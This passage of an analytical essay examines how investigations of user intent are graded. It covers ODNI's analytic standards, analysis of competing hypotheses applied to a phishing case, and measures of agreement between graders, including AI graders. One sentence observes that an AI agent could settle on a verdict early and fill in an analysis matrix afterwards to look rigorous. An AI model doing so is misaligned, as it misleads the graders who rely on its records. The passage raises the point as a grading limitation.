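Van Gelder thinks the standards contain a great deal of accumulated wisdom about intelligence reports. He objects mostly to how ODNI measures compliance with them.

One problem is that raters may reward the appearance of good analysis. To score the distinguishing standard properly, a rater has to do the hard work of identifying which assumptions an argument needs. A tired or bored rater can instead give points for a few sentences labelled as assumptions. Raters who used the guide in a study by van Gelder's colleagues complained that it encouraged this box-ticking. Analysts who notice what earns points can then write to please the raters. In the essay *Judgment Under Tempo*, Edmondson, a US naval intelligence analyst, similarly argues that digital tools that reward speed and legibility can make deeper understanding harder to sustain.

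It is also hard to find out how much box-ticking distorts the scores, because there is no independent measure of a report's quality. Van Gelder's colleagues compared scores from the guide with their own expert assessments, and the two broadly agreed. This is only mildly reassuring, because experts and raters could share a taste in reports that has nothing to do with the truth. Individual raters also agree poorly with each other, although combining three raters' scores helps.

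Van Gelder also complains that one standard can cover several things and that some standards overlap. The sourcing standard covers sources, data and methods, so it is unclear how to score a report that describes its sources carefully but never mentions its methods. The standards for alternatives and logic overlap because arguing that fraud is the best explanation means comparing it with the other explanations. An investigator who ignores the alternatives may therefore lose points twice for the same fault.

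Adding up the scores creates another problem. Van Gelder does not know whether ODNI calculates totals, but he expects managers to want them. Leaving out accuracy, the eight numbered standards give a maximum of 24 points. A report with terrible logic and perfect scores on the other standards would get 21, while a report that was good on every standard would get 16. Multiplying the scores would give the illogical report zero, but it would also give zero to an excellent report without a chart.

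Van Gelder prefers a rule his colleague Mark Burgman suggested, under which a report could be excellent overall only if its logic was excellent and everything else was at least good. This keeps a report with terrible logic from being rated excellent, but somebody still has to decide which standards are essential. Taken literally, the rule would also penalise the report without a chart. It seems better to publish the separate scores without combining them, at least for investigations of intent, where a reader needs to know whether the weakness is in the sources or the reasoning.

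His last complaint is that rating takes too much effort. To check that an analyst has covered every plausible hypothesis, a rater has to think through the problem too, which may take as long as writing the report. Van Gelder suggests that experts could start from full marks and deduct points for the faults they find. This would save time, but people notice a bad argument more easily than a missing one, and the worst fault in an investigation of intent may be failing to consider an innocent explanation.

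Bishop defends the standards in general terms, without answering van Gelder directly. He writes that supporters and many critics agree the standards are better than what the agencies had before, and that they improve the weakest analysis, if not the best. He also points out that the standards are meant to guide analysts as they write and to train new ones, as well as to grade their work. They can therefore be useful for teaching even if the scores are rough.

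The point about the floor is persuasive. Even a bored rater will notice a report with no alternatives in it, and box-ticking is a bigger problem when raters are trying to tell good reports from excellent ones. But Bishop goes too far in calling the standards necessary for good analysis, since agencies produced some good analysis before the standards existed. He also writes, citing work from 2011, that the standards have steadily improved analytic rigour, but the measure of improvement is the raters' own scores, which would rise whether analysts became better at analysis or only at meeting the rubric.

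### Grading the work as well as the report

A finished report may reveal little about how the analyst worked. Daniel Zelik, Emily Patterson and David Woods studied how professional intelligence analysts judge each other's work, and proposed a way to grade the analyst's process in *Measuring Attributes of Rigor in Information Analysis* (2010). They define rigour as doing enough to avoid a shallow conclusion, rather than as following a fixed procedure. A grader rates the work low, moderate or high on each of eight attributes.

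| Attribute | What the grader considers | Example from the phishing case |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis exploration | How seriously the analyst considered several explanations | Looking for evidence that the user is a tester or a student |
| Information search | How widely and deeply the analyst looked | Opening the recipient list and tracing the payment |
| Information validation | Whether the analyst checked claims against independent sources | Asking the employer whether it authorised the test |
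| Stance analysis | How well the analyst understood each source's viewpoint and motives | Recognising that a fraudster would also claim authorisation |
| Sensitivity analysis | How much the conclusion depends on particular evidence or assumptions | Working out whether the verdict would survive if the outside addresses belonged to contractors |
| Specialist collaboration | Whether the analyst consulted experts | Asking a professional tester whether such a list is normal |
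| Information synthesis | Whether the analyst combined the evidence or merely listed it | Considering what the card and the list mean together |
| Explanation critique | Whether other people challenged the reasoning | Having a colleague argue that the user is innocent |

Several of these resemble ODNI's standards. Hypothesis exploration is close to analysis of alternatives, and stance analysis covers part of sourcing. The biggest difference is in searching, consulting specialists and inviting criticism, which an analyst could do well or badly without the report showing it. ODNI requires analysts to use all available sources, but this is a general requirement, not one of the nine standards in the scoring guide.

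The same investigator can score well on one of the two measures and poorly on the other. The investigator who wrote the second phishing report scored well on uncertainty by admitting that nobody had contacted the employer, but deserves a low rating on information validation because an email to the employer might have settled the matter. The first investigator may have sent that email, received a denial and forgotten to mention it, in which case the first investigation was better even though its report was worse.

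To find this out, a grader needs the investigator's notes, a log of their searches or an interview. Interviews are the least reliable of these, because people tend to remember their reasoning as tidier than it was. Looking at the work also takes longer than reading a report.

A high rating on every attribute also isn't always worth the effort. A company that reviews thousands of suspected spam accounts can't consult a specialist about each one, and trying to would be foolish when the worst result of a mistake is a wrongly closed account that the user can appeal to reopen. A threat to kill someone deserves much more work. Graders therefore have to decide how much rigour each kind of case needs before they can call an investigation inadequate.

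## Do structured analytic techniques improve an investigation?

Structured analytic techniques are fixed procedures for laying out hypotheses, evidence or assumptions so that other people can check them. In an investigator's notes, they sometimes appear as a table of hypotheses or a list of assumptions with comments. Using a technique deserves credit only if it helps, and when researchers have tested the best-known one, it has rarely made people more accurate. The techniques became a staple of analysts' training in the United States and Britain after the failures over 11 September and Iraq, and a rater applying ODNI's standard on alternatives will probably be glad to see one.

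### Three simple techniques

In a key assumptions check, the investigator writes down every assumption the verdict depends on, then asks how likely each one is to be true and what would follow if it were false. In the phishing case, an investigator who finds the company card reassuring is assuming that the company knows about the payment.

A devil's advocate argues against the verdict that everyone else favours. If the team thinks the user is a fraudster, the advocate makes the best case that the user is an honest tester. But colleagues may not take the argument seriously when they know the advocate has to disagree.

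The premortem, devised by the psychologist Gary Klein, avoids this by making everyone a critic. The team imagines that it is months later and the verdict has proved wrong, and each member writes down how that happened. Hindsight is a problem for graders, but here it helps the team find weaknesses while it can still fix them.

Unlike these techniques, analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) includes a rule for getting from the evidence to a verdict, so researchers can check whether people who use it reach the right answer.

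### How analysis of competing hypotheses works

Richards Heuer developed ACH for CIA analysts who were working on especially difficult problems. Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, set it out in a chapter called *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*. He thought that most analysts pick the explanation that seems likeliest, look for evidence that fits it, and stop when they have enough. Unfortunately, most of that evidence usually fits other explanations too. ACH has eight steps:

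1. List the hypotheses. Heuer recommends doing this in a group, because people are bad at thinking of every possibility on their own. The group should drop a hypothesis only if there is evidence against it, not because nobody has found evidence for it.
2. List the evidence and arguments for and against each hypothesis, including the analyst's own assumptions. The analyst asks what they would expect to see if each hypothesis were true, and notes anything that is missing. An honest phishing tester, for example, should have a letter of authorisation.
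3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one piece of evidence at a time and mark whether it is consistent with each hypothesis, inconsistent with it or irrelevant.
4. Refine the matrix. The analyst may reword, add or merge hypotheses, and removes evidence that doesn't help to choose between them.
5. Work down the columns and try to reject hypotheses. The one with the fewest inconsistencies is probably the most likely.
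6. Find the few items that the conclusion depends on, and ask what would change if they were wrong, misleading or open to another reading.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, and explain why the analyst rejected the others.
8. Name future events that would change the conclusion. Analysts who do this in advance will find it harder to explain those events away.

The matrix is meant to show each item's diagnosticity, which is how strongly it favours one hypothesis over another. In Heuer's example, a high temperature is good evidence that a patient is ill but poor evidence about which illness they have, because many illnesses cause fever. The phishing user's request for a login page has low diagnosticity for the same reason.

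Heuer illustrates the warning in step 1 with India's 1998 nuclear tests. US intelligence had reported no sign that India would test soon. He argues that analysts using ACH would have considered the hypothesis that India was planning a test and hiding the preparations, and would have seen that this hypothesis predicted an absence of evidence. He wrote this after the tests, so hindsight may have made the hypothesis look more obvious than it was. Still, the advice suits investigations of intent, because a careful fraudster also tries to leave no evidence.

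### The phishing case in a matrix

The investigator can fill in a matrix for the phishing account by asking how likely each piece of evidence would be if each hypothesis were true. Heuer suggests this question as an optional refinement of step 3. The percentages below are invented, and the investigator treats evidence as inconsistent with a hypothesis if its likelihood under that hypothesis is 10% or less.

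| Evidence | Fraud | Authorised testing | Curious student |
|---|---|---|---|
| User claims authorisation | 60%, consistent | 90%, consistent | 10%, inconsistent |
| Addresses lie outside the employer | 50%, consistent | 5%, inconsistent | 5%, inconsistent |
| Verified company card | 10%, inconsistent | 50%, consistent | 5%, inconsistent |
| Number of inconsistencies | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The student drops out, and fraud and testing tie at one inconsistency each.

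Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, uses the percentages themselves. It also needs a prior for each hypothesis, which is how likely the investigator thought it was before seeing the evidence. Suppose the priors are 0.3 for fraud, 0.5 for testing and 0.2 for a student. The investigator multiplies each prior by the three likelihoods in its column:

- fraud: 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.009
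- testing: 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.01125
- student: 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.00005

Dividing each result by their total, 0.0203, gives 44% for fraud, 55% for testing and 0.2% for a student.

The count leaves out several things, including how diagnostic each item is, which is measured by the ratio of its likelihoods under the two hypotheses. The outside addresses are ten times as likely to come from a fraudster as from a tester, and the card is only five times as likely to come from a tester as from a fraudster, but they cancel out in the matrix. The claim of authorisation favours testing by 1.5 to 1, but it doesn't affect the count because it is consistent with both hypotheses.

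The count also leaves out the priors, which decide the result here. The three pieces of evidence together favour fraud by 4 to 3 (10 ÷ 5 ÷ 1.5). Testing is ahead only because the investigator initially thought testers were more common than fraudsters, by 5 to 3.

If honest testers almost never have outside addresses on their lists, the 5% in the table should be 1%. The matrix would still show a tie, but under Bayes' rule the probability of fraud would rise to 80% and the probability of testing would fall to 20%.

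Later versions of ACH let the analyst mark evidence as "highly inconsistent" with a hypothesis, which counts double. This doesn't reliably help. If evidence with a probability of 5% or less under a hypothesis counts double against it, testing gets an inconsistency score of two and fraud gets one. ACH then ranks fraud first even with the original numbers, for which testing is more probable by Bayes' rule.

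An investigator could fairly object that nobody knows whether honest testers write to outsiders 5% or 1% of the time. With these priors, fraud and testing are equally probable if the figure is 4%, and fraud reaches about 65%, which an investigator might call "likely", when the figure is near 2%. No one can make such fine distinctions by intuition. But the verdict depends on this figure even if the investigator avoids numbers. The calculation at least shows the investigator what to find out next, which is the purpose of Heuer's step 6.

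Multiplying the likelihoods also assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent under any one hypothesis, which they may not be. Perhaps honest tests with outside addresses mostly happen at large firms that use contractors, and large firms nearly always pay by company card. If that makes the chance of a card 90% instead of 50%, the probability of testing rises from 55% to 69%. An investigator who notices such connections can account for them with Bayes' rule, but ACH has analysts mark each row separately and offers no way to record them.

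Heuer calls the number of minuses a rough ranking, and he writes that the analyst must make the decision rather than take it from the matrix. The criticism applies more strongly to the later versions that Heuer helped write, which add up the inconsistencies into a score and rank the hypotheses by it.

### A test with British analysts

The most detailed experiment on ACH involved 50 trainees at a British intelligence organisation, who had worked as analysts for 14 months on average. *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) describes how the trainees worked, and *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) analyses the probabilities they gave. Because both papers study the same people, they count as one piece of evidence.

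Half of the analysts, chosen at random, received half a day of training in ACH and were told to use it. The others worked however they liked and had the training afterwards. All of them had to judge which of four tribes a man captured in a fictional region came from: the Acanda (5% of the population), the Bango (20%), the Conda (30%) or the Dengo (45%). They learned 12 facts about him, such as that he was under 40 and spoke a certain language, and how common each characteristic was in each tribe. In the scenario, a truth serum guaranteed that his answers were honest.

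If the 12 facts are treated as independent, Bayes' rule makes him most likely a Conda (46%), followed by Dengo (31%), Bango (15%) and Acanda (8%). The table shows how the analysts did. Totals are smaller where some people's answers could not be assessed.

| | ACH group | Untrained group |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Identified all 12 facts as relevant | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
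| Used the sizes of the tribes | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Checked what the conclusion depended on | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Ranked two or more tribes as equal | 20 of 25 | 3 of 16 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own earlier ratings | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

ACH made the analysts more thorough, but no more likely to be right. Both groups did only a little better than the 25% expected from guessing. The ACH group's probability estimates were off by 26 percentage points on average and the untrained group's by 21, compared with 33 for random numbers. The difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance in a sample this small.

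The ACH matrix seemed to help analysts recognise diagnostic evidence. Mandel and colleagues asked the analysts how useful each fact was and compared their ratings with a mathematical measure of usefulness. The correlation was 0.68 in the ACH group and 0.17 in the untrained group. But within the ACH group, those who were best at recognising diagnostic evidence were hardly any more accurate about the tribe, apparently because they had no good way to turn what they had noticed into a probability.

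The task was about as unfavorable to ACH as a task could be. If an analyst marks a fact as inconsistent with a tribe whenever 25% or fewer of its members would match the prisoner, every tribe has exactly five inconsistencies. If matches of 10% or less count double, every tribe has seven. This helps explain why so many of the ACH group reported ties. The sizes of the tribes also changed the best answer. If all four had been equally common, the best answer would have been the Acanda, at 36% to the Conda's 33%.

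So the experiment is good evidence that ACH fails when the answer depends on base rates, and weaker evidence about cases where the facts rule out all but one hypothesis. Investigations of intent often depend on base rates. If 10 in 100,000 flagged accounts belong to future attackers, an investigator who omits that rate from the matrix will badly overestimate the danger from a user whose messages fit an attack.

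Only five of the 25 people in the ACH group relied on inconsistent evidence alone, as they had been trained to do. Nineteen added up the evidence for and against each hypothesis, which Dhami and colleagues think was an improvement because it throws away less information. They note that even the British Ministry of Defence's handbook uses the name ACH for a different method, in which analysts score how probable the evidence would be under each hypothesis and then add up the scores. So a grader who reads that an investigator "used ACH" can't be sure what the investigator did.

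Supporters of ACH object that real investigations are far messier than the tribe task. Mandel and colleagues reply that they see no reason why a method that doesn't help with tidy evidence should help with messy evidence. Their reply is convincing about weighing evidence, but the task supplied all four hypotheses, so nobody had to think of them. An investigator who has never considered that the user might be a tester could gain a lot from step 1.

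### Other experiments

An early study, *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004), gave ACH some support. It tested whether people who favoured a hypothesis interpreted later evidence as supporting it. ACH reduced this bias in participants with no experience as analysts, but not in experienced analysts, who had shown less of it to begin with. The study had only 24 participants, so neither result is secure.

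Later tests were mostly negative. In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, Karvetski and Mandel (2020) gave 227 people evidence that might or might not be true. Those who used ACH were no better than the others at giving consistent probabilities, such as ones that added up to 100%. Karvetski and Mandel also cite an experiment by Martha Whitesmith (2019), which used a scenario based on the intelligence about Iraqi weapons. ACH didn't reduce confirmation bias or the effect of the order in which people read the evidence, but the groups were small enough that she could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

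*Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (2021) comes closest to a criminal investigation. The researchers expected that people judging a case would favour evidence of guilt, and that ACH would correct this. Instead, both groups preferred questions that might clear the suspect and gave more weight to evidence of innocence, so there was no bias towards guilt for ACH to reduce. Participants also failed, again, to apply the method properly.

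*Flexible versus structured support for reasoning* (Stromer-Galley, Rossini and colleagues, 2021) reports the best result for any technique. The researchers compared American graduates, recruited online, who reasoned unaided, followed a typical technique with a fixed order of steps, or used TRACE, a web application that let them move between tasks as they wished. The TRACE users reasoned best, which suggests that the rigid order of steps may be part of the problem with methods such as ACH. However, the researchers graded the quality of the reasoning, so this doesn't show that TRACE users reached the truth more often.

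Giving an AI model a structure for its evidence has had mixed results too. In *LLM Augmentations to support Analytical Reasoning over Multiple Documents*, Yousuf, Defelice and colleagues (2024) gave language models a tree in which to store evidence and link it to hypotheses. They used three training exercises for analysts, each of which hides a plot among dozens of reports. On one exercise, the tree method scored 0.81 out of 1 for separating relevant reports from irrelevant ones, while a simpler method that grouped similar documents scored 0.65. But the models' accounts of the plot remained superficial. The models did not use ACH, and those tested, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are now far out of date. A current agent could put a likelihood in every cell of a large matrix in seconds, but it would still need a basis for those likelihoods.

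### Could a technique make judgments worse?

Chang, Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock (2018) argue in *Restructuring Structured Analytic Techniques in Intelligence* that the techniques could do harm. Most biases have an opposite. For example, people can be too confident or not confident enough, and they can cling to a first impression or abandon it too soon. A technique that pushes people away from one mistake may push them into the opposite one, and agencies don't measure whether this happens.

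The worry is realistic when it comes to confidence. Heuer writes that people who use ACH commonly become less sure of what they thought they knew, and he thinks this doubt may well be justified. But Mandel and colleagues cite earlier research in which intelligence analysts' strategic forecasts were already underconfident. ACH would make this problem worse if investigators at an AI company share it, but might help if they are overconfident. The company would have to find out whether its investigators are underconfident or overconfident before it made everyone use the method.

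Chang and colleagues also argue that ACH may add noise, meaning differences between judgments that ought to be the same. ACH divides one big judgment into many small ones because small judgments are supposed to be easier. But each small judgment can vary from person to person, and the variations may add up.

Mandel and colleagues give an example with three analysts who agree about all the evidence. Five items count weakly against hypothesis A, and three items count somewhat more strongly against hypothesis B. The analysts differ only in how strong an item must be before they mark it as "highly inconsistent", worth two points. All three give A five points. The first analyst marks all three items against B as highly inconsistent, for six points, and so prefers A. The second marks two of them, for five points, and has a tie. The third marks none, for three points, and prefers B. (The paper gives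 the first and third rankings the wrong way round, but the example still works.)

Individual analysts often score evidence inconsistently. In the tribe experiment, only one of the 25 people using ACH applied the same scoring rule to every fact, compared with four of the nine untrained analysts whose scoring could be checked.

Mandel wrote or co-wrote much of this criticism, including both papers on the tribe task, so the papers aren't all independent evidence against ACH. But Whitesmith and the legal researchers worked separately and didn't find the benefits that supporters expect either.

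### The defence that ACH opens reasoning to inspection

Defenders can concede much of this and still recommend ACH, because accuracy was never its only purpose. Heuer writes in his chapter that no procedure can guarantee a correct answer, but he does promise an audit trail. If two analysts disagree about the conclusion, they can use the matrix to find the exact cell where they differ. Stromer-Galley and colleagues report that in a 2009 lecture Heuer objected to testing ACH by its accuracy at all, since a sound estimate can still turn out wrong, and preferred to test the quality of the analysis.

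That is a good reason not to judge the method by one verdict, but it doesn't explain the poor results of the tribe experiment. The researchers compared the analysts' answers with the probabilities that the evidence supported, so bad luck couldn't lower an analyst's score.

The same experiment offers mixed evidence on the audit trail. Nine of the 25 people in the ACH group reached a conclusion that didn't match their own matrix, so their matrices were misleading records of how they had decided. But a grader could see the mismatch, which makes even these matrices more useful than no record. In the untrained group, nine people wrote down too little for anyone to check whether their conclusion followed from their earlier judgments.

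### What a grader can infer from a matrix

Suppose the investigator of the phishing account hands in a matrix with the report. The grader can check whether it includes the tester, the student and the company card, and whether the conclusion follows from the marks. If the investigator concluded "fraud" but the matrix shows a tie, the investigator should be able to explain what broke the tie. It may have been a belief about how common fraud is, which ACH doesn't require but the report should include.

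The grader can't tell from the finished matrix whether it came before the verdict. A human investigator or AI agent that decided on fraud in the first minute can fill in the cells afterwards to match. Dated drafts would help, particularly if they show a mark or a hypothesis changing when new evidence arrived. Like a finished report, a complete matrix also doesn't show that the search was good.

Awarding points just for using a technique would be a mistake. In the tribe experiment, it would have given higher marks to the group that used base rates less and was no more accurate. It would also penalise an investigator who considered every hypothesis in two clear paragraphs without using one. Graders do better to assess what the investigator did, with or without a table, such as whether they looked for evidence against their favoured explanation or worked out which fact could overturn the verdict.

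A matrix is most useful when the grader disagrees with it. If the investigator thinks 1% of honest testers would have outside addresses on their lists and the grader thinks 5%, they will reach opposite verdicts from the same evidence, even if both are careful. They can try to settle the disagreement by counting how many past accounts whose employers confirmed the test had such addresses.

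## How far do graders agree, and what does their agreement show?

Two careful graders can give the same investigation different scores. If this happens often, a score depends more on the grader than on the investigation. Anyone who relies on process scores therefore needs to find out how often a second grader would give the same score.

### Four measures of agreement

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of cases that two graders score the same. But two graders who pass almost everything will agree most of the time, even if neither reads the reports.

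Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the graders' agreement with the agreement they would reach if each gave out the same number of passes and fails, but at random:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if the graders always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance. It suits two graders who sort cases into categories, such as adequate and inadequate. If the categories have an order, as ODNI's grades from Poor to Excellent do, a weighted version of kappa treats small disagreements as less serious than large ones.

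Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works for any number of graders and can be calculated when some scores are missing, and researchers can choose how to measure the distance between two scores. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, used it for a panel of five AI graders, counting every disagreement equally on yes-or-no questions and treating larger gaps as worse on 5-point scales.

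The intraclass correlation (ICC) suits numerical scores, such as a report's total marks. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the reports, rather than from differences between graders or random error. *Handbook of Inter-Rater Reliability* (Gwet, 2021) has one volume on the ICC and another on measures for categories. If one grader always gives two points less than another, some versions of the ICC ignore the gap and others count it as disagreement. The gap matters if a report has to reach a fixed pass mark, but not if the same graders score every report and the scores are only used to rank them.

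### Why equal agreement can give unequal kappas

Suppose two graders each decide whether 100 investigations are adequate. Both call the same 80 adequate and the same 4 inadequate, so they agree on 84%. They disagree about the other 16, and each grader is more lenient in 8 of those.

Each grader says "adequate" 88 times. If they gave those verdicts at random, both would say "adequate" 77.4% of the time (0.88 × 0.88) and both would say "inadequate" 1.4% of the time (0.12 × 0.12). Chance agreement is therefore 78.9%, and kappa is (0.84 − 0.789) ÷ (1 − 0.789), or about 0.24.

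Now suppose the graders get a worse batch. Both call 42 investigations adequate and 42 inadequate, and they split over the other 16 as before. They still agree on 84%, but each says "adequate" only 50 times, so chance agreement is 50% and kappa is (0.84 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.68.

The difference comes from the base rate of bad investigations. When nearly every case belongs in one category, graders can agree often without showing any skill. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), experts gave the top mark for fluency to 86% of 1,600 summaries, so an AI grader that always gave the top mark would match them 86% of the time. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives an extreme example in which two graders pass everything. They agree 100% of the time, but their kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

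The low kappa in the first batch, 0.24, seems to reflect real disagreement about which investigations are inadequate. Some statisticians regard it as a flaw in the formula, since graders don't give out verdicts at random. But of the 12 investigations that one grader calls inadequate, the other agrees about only 4, so a company that wants to find its bad investigations would get a very different list from each grader.

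Statisticians have proposed several remedies. One sets chance agreement at 50%, whatever the graders do. Another, Gwet's AC1 coefficient, assumes that graders guess only in hard cases, and that few cases are hard when almost all fall in one category. With two categories, its chance agreement is 2q(1 − q), where q is the share of cases called adequate, averaged across graders. In the first batch this is 2 × 0.88 × 0.12 = 0.21, so AC1 is (0.84 − 0.21) ÷ (1 − 0.21), or 0.80.

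A third option is to report agreement separately for each verdict. In the first batch, the two graders give 24 "inadequate" verdicts in total, and for 8 of them (33%) the other grader gives the same verdict.

| | First batch | Second batch |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | 84% | 84% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.24 | 0.68 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.25 | 0.68 |
| Kappa with chance fixed at 50% | 0.68 | 0.68 |
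| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Agreement on "adequate" | 91% | 84% |
| Agreement on "inadequate" | 33% | 84% |

AC1 is higher for the first batch, even though the graders can't agree on which investigations in that batch are bad, so it is a poor replacement for kappa here. The two separate percentages are more useful than any single coefficient because they show where the graders disagree.

Sampling more borderline and bad cases also helps. If 2% of investigations are bad, a random sample of 100 contains about two, and missing one cuts a grader's detection rate by 50 percentage points. Jarmak compares this with a sample of 40 routine, 40 borderline and 40 bad cases. An evaluator who uses the second sample has to weight the results by how common each kind of case is among all investigations.

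A reported "consensus" can also reflect weak agreement. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports that at least two of three experts gave the same answer to 92% of 336 multiple-choice questions about research papers, yet Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.34. The researchers thought alpha was too sensitive to single dissenters. But agreement between two people out of three is a weak standard, and on a yes-or-no question at least two of the three must give the same answer.

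### A test of the intelligence agencies' rubric

In a study published in 2019, Van Gelder's colleagues at the University of Melbourne tested how reliably people can apply ODNI's scoring guide. Their 15 raters had finished or were working on research degrees, mostly in the humanities, and had experience marking essays. None had used the tradecraft standards before.

The raters scored 64 reports on four invented intelligence problems, each of which came with all the information needed to solve it. The writers were trying out an online reasoning platform, and included its developers, junior intelligence analysts and members of the public. The rubric covered eight of the nine standards in ICD 203. The researchers left out consistency because there were no earlier reports to be consistent with.

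During two hours of training, groups of three marked a sample report, compared their marks with other groups and argued until everyone read the criteria the same way. They then repeated this with two more reports. Over four days, each rater scored all 64 reports alone and in random order. The researchers calculated the ICC of the total scores, using a version that counts differences in raters' harshness as disagreement.

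| Raters whose scores are averaged | ICC |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 0.77 |
| 15 | 0.90 |

By a common convention, an ICC below 0.40 is poor, 0.60 to 0.74 is good, and above 0.75 is excellent. The reliability of a single rater's scores was therefore poor, even after training, yet most raters said they were "fairly" or "somewhat" confident in their scores. The researchers advise agencies to use at least three raters and to treat one rater's score with extreme caution. Even three may not be enough, because the ICC of 0.61 for three raters is an average over every possible trio, with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 0.80.

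Much of the disagreement was about the rubric's standard for charts and other visuals. Without that standard, three raters reached 0.76, about as good as six raters using the full rubric. Graders of investigations of intent can drop it without losing anything.

Real intelligence problems are harder than those in the Melbourne study, which would probably lower agreement. ODNI's raters have more practice, which may make them more consistent, but the researchers left that question open. ODNI's raters also discuss each report and agree on a joint evaluation, whereas the Melbourne researchers averaged the scores. Nobody has tested which method works better. The study also didn't test whether the highly rated reports were right.

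### Why averaging several graders helps

The Spearman-Brown formula predicts how much reliability improves when several graders score the same work. Suppose one grader's scores have a variance of 1, of which 0.4 comes from the quality of the reports and 0.6 from the grader's errors. That grader's reliability is 0.4.

Averaging the scores of three graders leaves the 0.4 unchanged, since all three are looking at the same reports. But their errors partly cancel out, which divides the error variance by three and leaves 0.2. Reliability is now 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.2) = 0.67. With five graders the error variance falls to 0.12, and reliability rises to 0.4 ÷ 0.52 = 0.77. For k graders who each have reliability r, the formula is:

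reliability of the average = kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

Given the Melbourne figure for one rater, the formula predicts 0.63 for three raters and 0.78 for six, close to what the researchers found. It would take seven raters to reach 0.80.

The formula assumes that the graders are equally reliable and that their errors are independent. The second assumption matters more, because the 0.4 measures everything the graders have in common, including shared mistakes. If a quarter of it comes from a shared preference for long reports, the average of a thousand graders will be almost perfectly reliable, but a quarter of the variation in that average will still reflect length.

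### What raises agreement

Calibration on shared cases, as in the Melbourne training, lets raters discover where their standards differ. One rater may credit a caveat that another considers padding, and neither will know until they compare marks. It is unclear how much this helped in Melbourne, because every rater had the training.

Specific criteria seem to help AI graders as well. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) summarises two earlier experiments. In one, ChatGPT marked medical students' answers about 0.4 points higher than human graders did on a 5-point scale, and the difference disappeared when it had a rubric for each question. In the other, it agreed poorly with human graders until it had standard criteria, and then agreed well.

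Splitting a judgment into smaller items should also help graders agree. They can easily disagree about whether the investigator of the phishing account searched well enough, but they are less likely to disagree about whether the investigator opened the recipient list or whether the report mentions the company card.

A physics laboratory at Stanford used this method to grade an AI agent. Gomez, Bittner and colleagues (2026), in *HERA*, had the agent work out how the layers of carbon atoms were stacked in two electronic devices. It did so in six sessions, two of them without the laboratory's written guidance on how to measure and interpret. They then graded its reasoning as follows:

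1. An AI model extracted 151 claims from the agent's notebooks and chat logs. Some interpreted the data, some concerned the choice of measurements, and the rest were verdicts.
2. The researchers split the claims into 561 items that an expert could check separately, and fixed this list before any grading began.
3. They removed names, dates and other clues to which session a claim came from, then shuffled the claims from all six sessions together.
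4. An expert marked each item correct (1), partly correct (0.5), wrong (0) or unverifiable. This took him between 8 and 12 hours.
5. A second expert marked 56 of the claims, containing 212 items, in the same way.

Shuffling the claims and removing identifying clues prevented both experts from favouring a session because of the model that ran it. Both were asked to flag any claim whose session they recognised, and neither flagged any. But the first expert had already measured the devices and reached his own conclusion about them, which could have influenced his grading.

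The two experts gave the same grade to 65% of the 145 items they both graded, and weighted kappa was 0.38. Gomez and colleagues had predicted at least 70%. The 65% figure overstates their agreement because it leaves out every item that either expert called unverifiable. The first expert called 24 items unverifiable and the second 51, but only 8 items were on both lists. If "unverifiable" counts as a grade, the experts agreed on 102 of the 212 items, or 48%.

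Splitting the claims showed where the experts disagreed, although it did not produce good agreement. They agreed on 78% of items about what to measure but only 57% of items about what the data meant. When the data were poor, the first expert tended to mark an item down before he looked at the argument. The second marked the argument itself and wrote a note if the agent had left out a warning about the data. A written rule about poor data might remove much of this disagreement. Only the first expert graded whole sessions, so the study can't show whether two experts would have agreed more or less without splitting the claims.

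The disagreement could have changed the study's conclusion. Both experts scored all four guided sessions higher than the two unguided ones, as the researchers had predicted. But the second expert's scores for the lowest-scoring guided session and the highest-scoring unguided one differed by only 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the claims both experts graded, that unguided session scored 0.53 with the first expert and 0.80 with the second.

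A list of claims also leaves out whatever the agent never thought of. If the agent never considers that the phishing user might be a tester, graders have no claim about testers to mark wrong. To catch such omissions, graders need some items that they wrote before reading the investigation, or a separate reading of the whole investigation.

Blinding does not always raise agreement. If both graders expect a famous AI model to do well, hiding its name may make them agree less. The agreement that remains is more informative because it comes from the work they read. Graders of an investigation into intent should not know who or what carried it out, or what the user later did.

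### How well AI graders match experts

Seven human graders for every investigation would be too expensive for most companies, so AI models are a tempting alternative. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used them to grade investigations of hacked computers. AI agents reported how the intruders had got in and what they had left behind. Three AI models then graded the reports against checkpoints that security experts had designed. Using three was meant to reduce the effect of any one model's bias.

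Wang and colleagues staged the attacks, so their graders had known answers to check against. Legal work is often more open-ended. In *LexRubric* (2026), an AI grader agreed with legal experts on 79% of items, with a kappa of 0.59.

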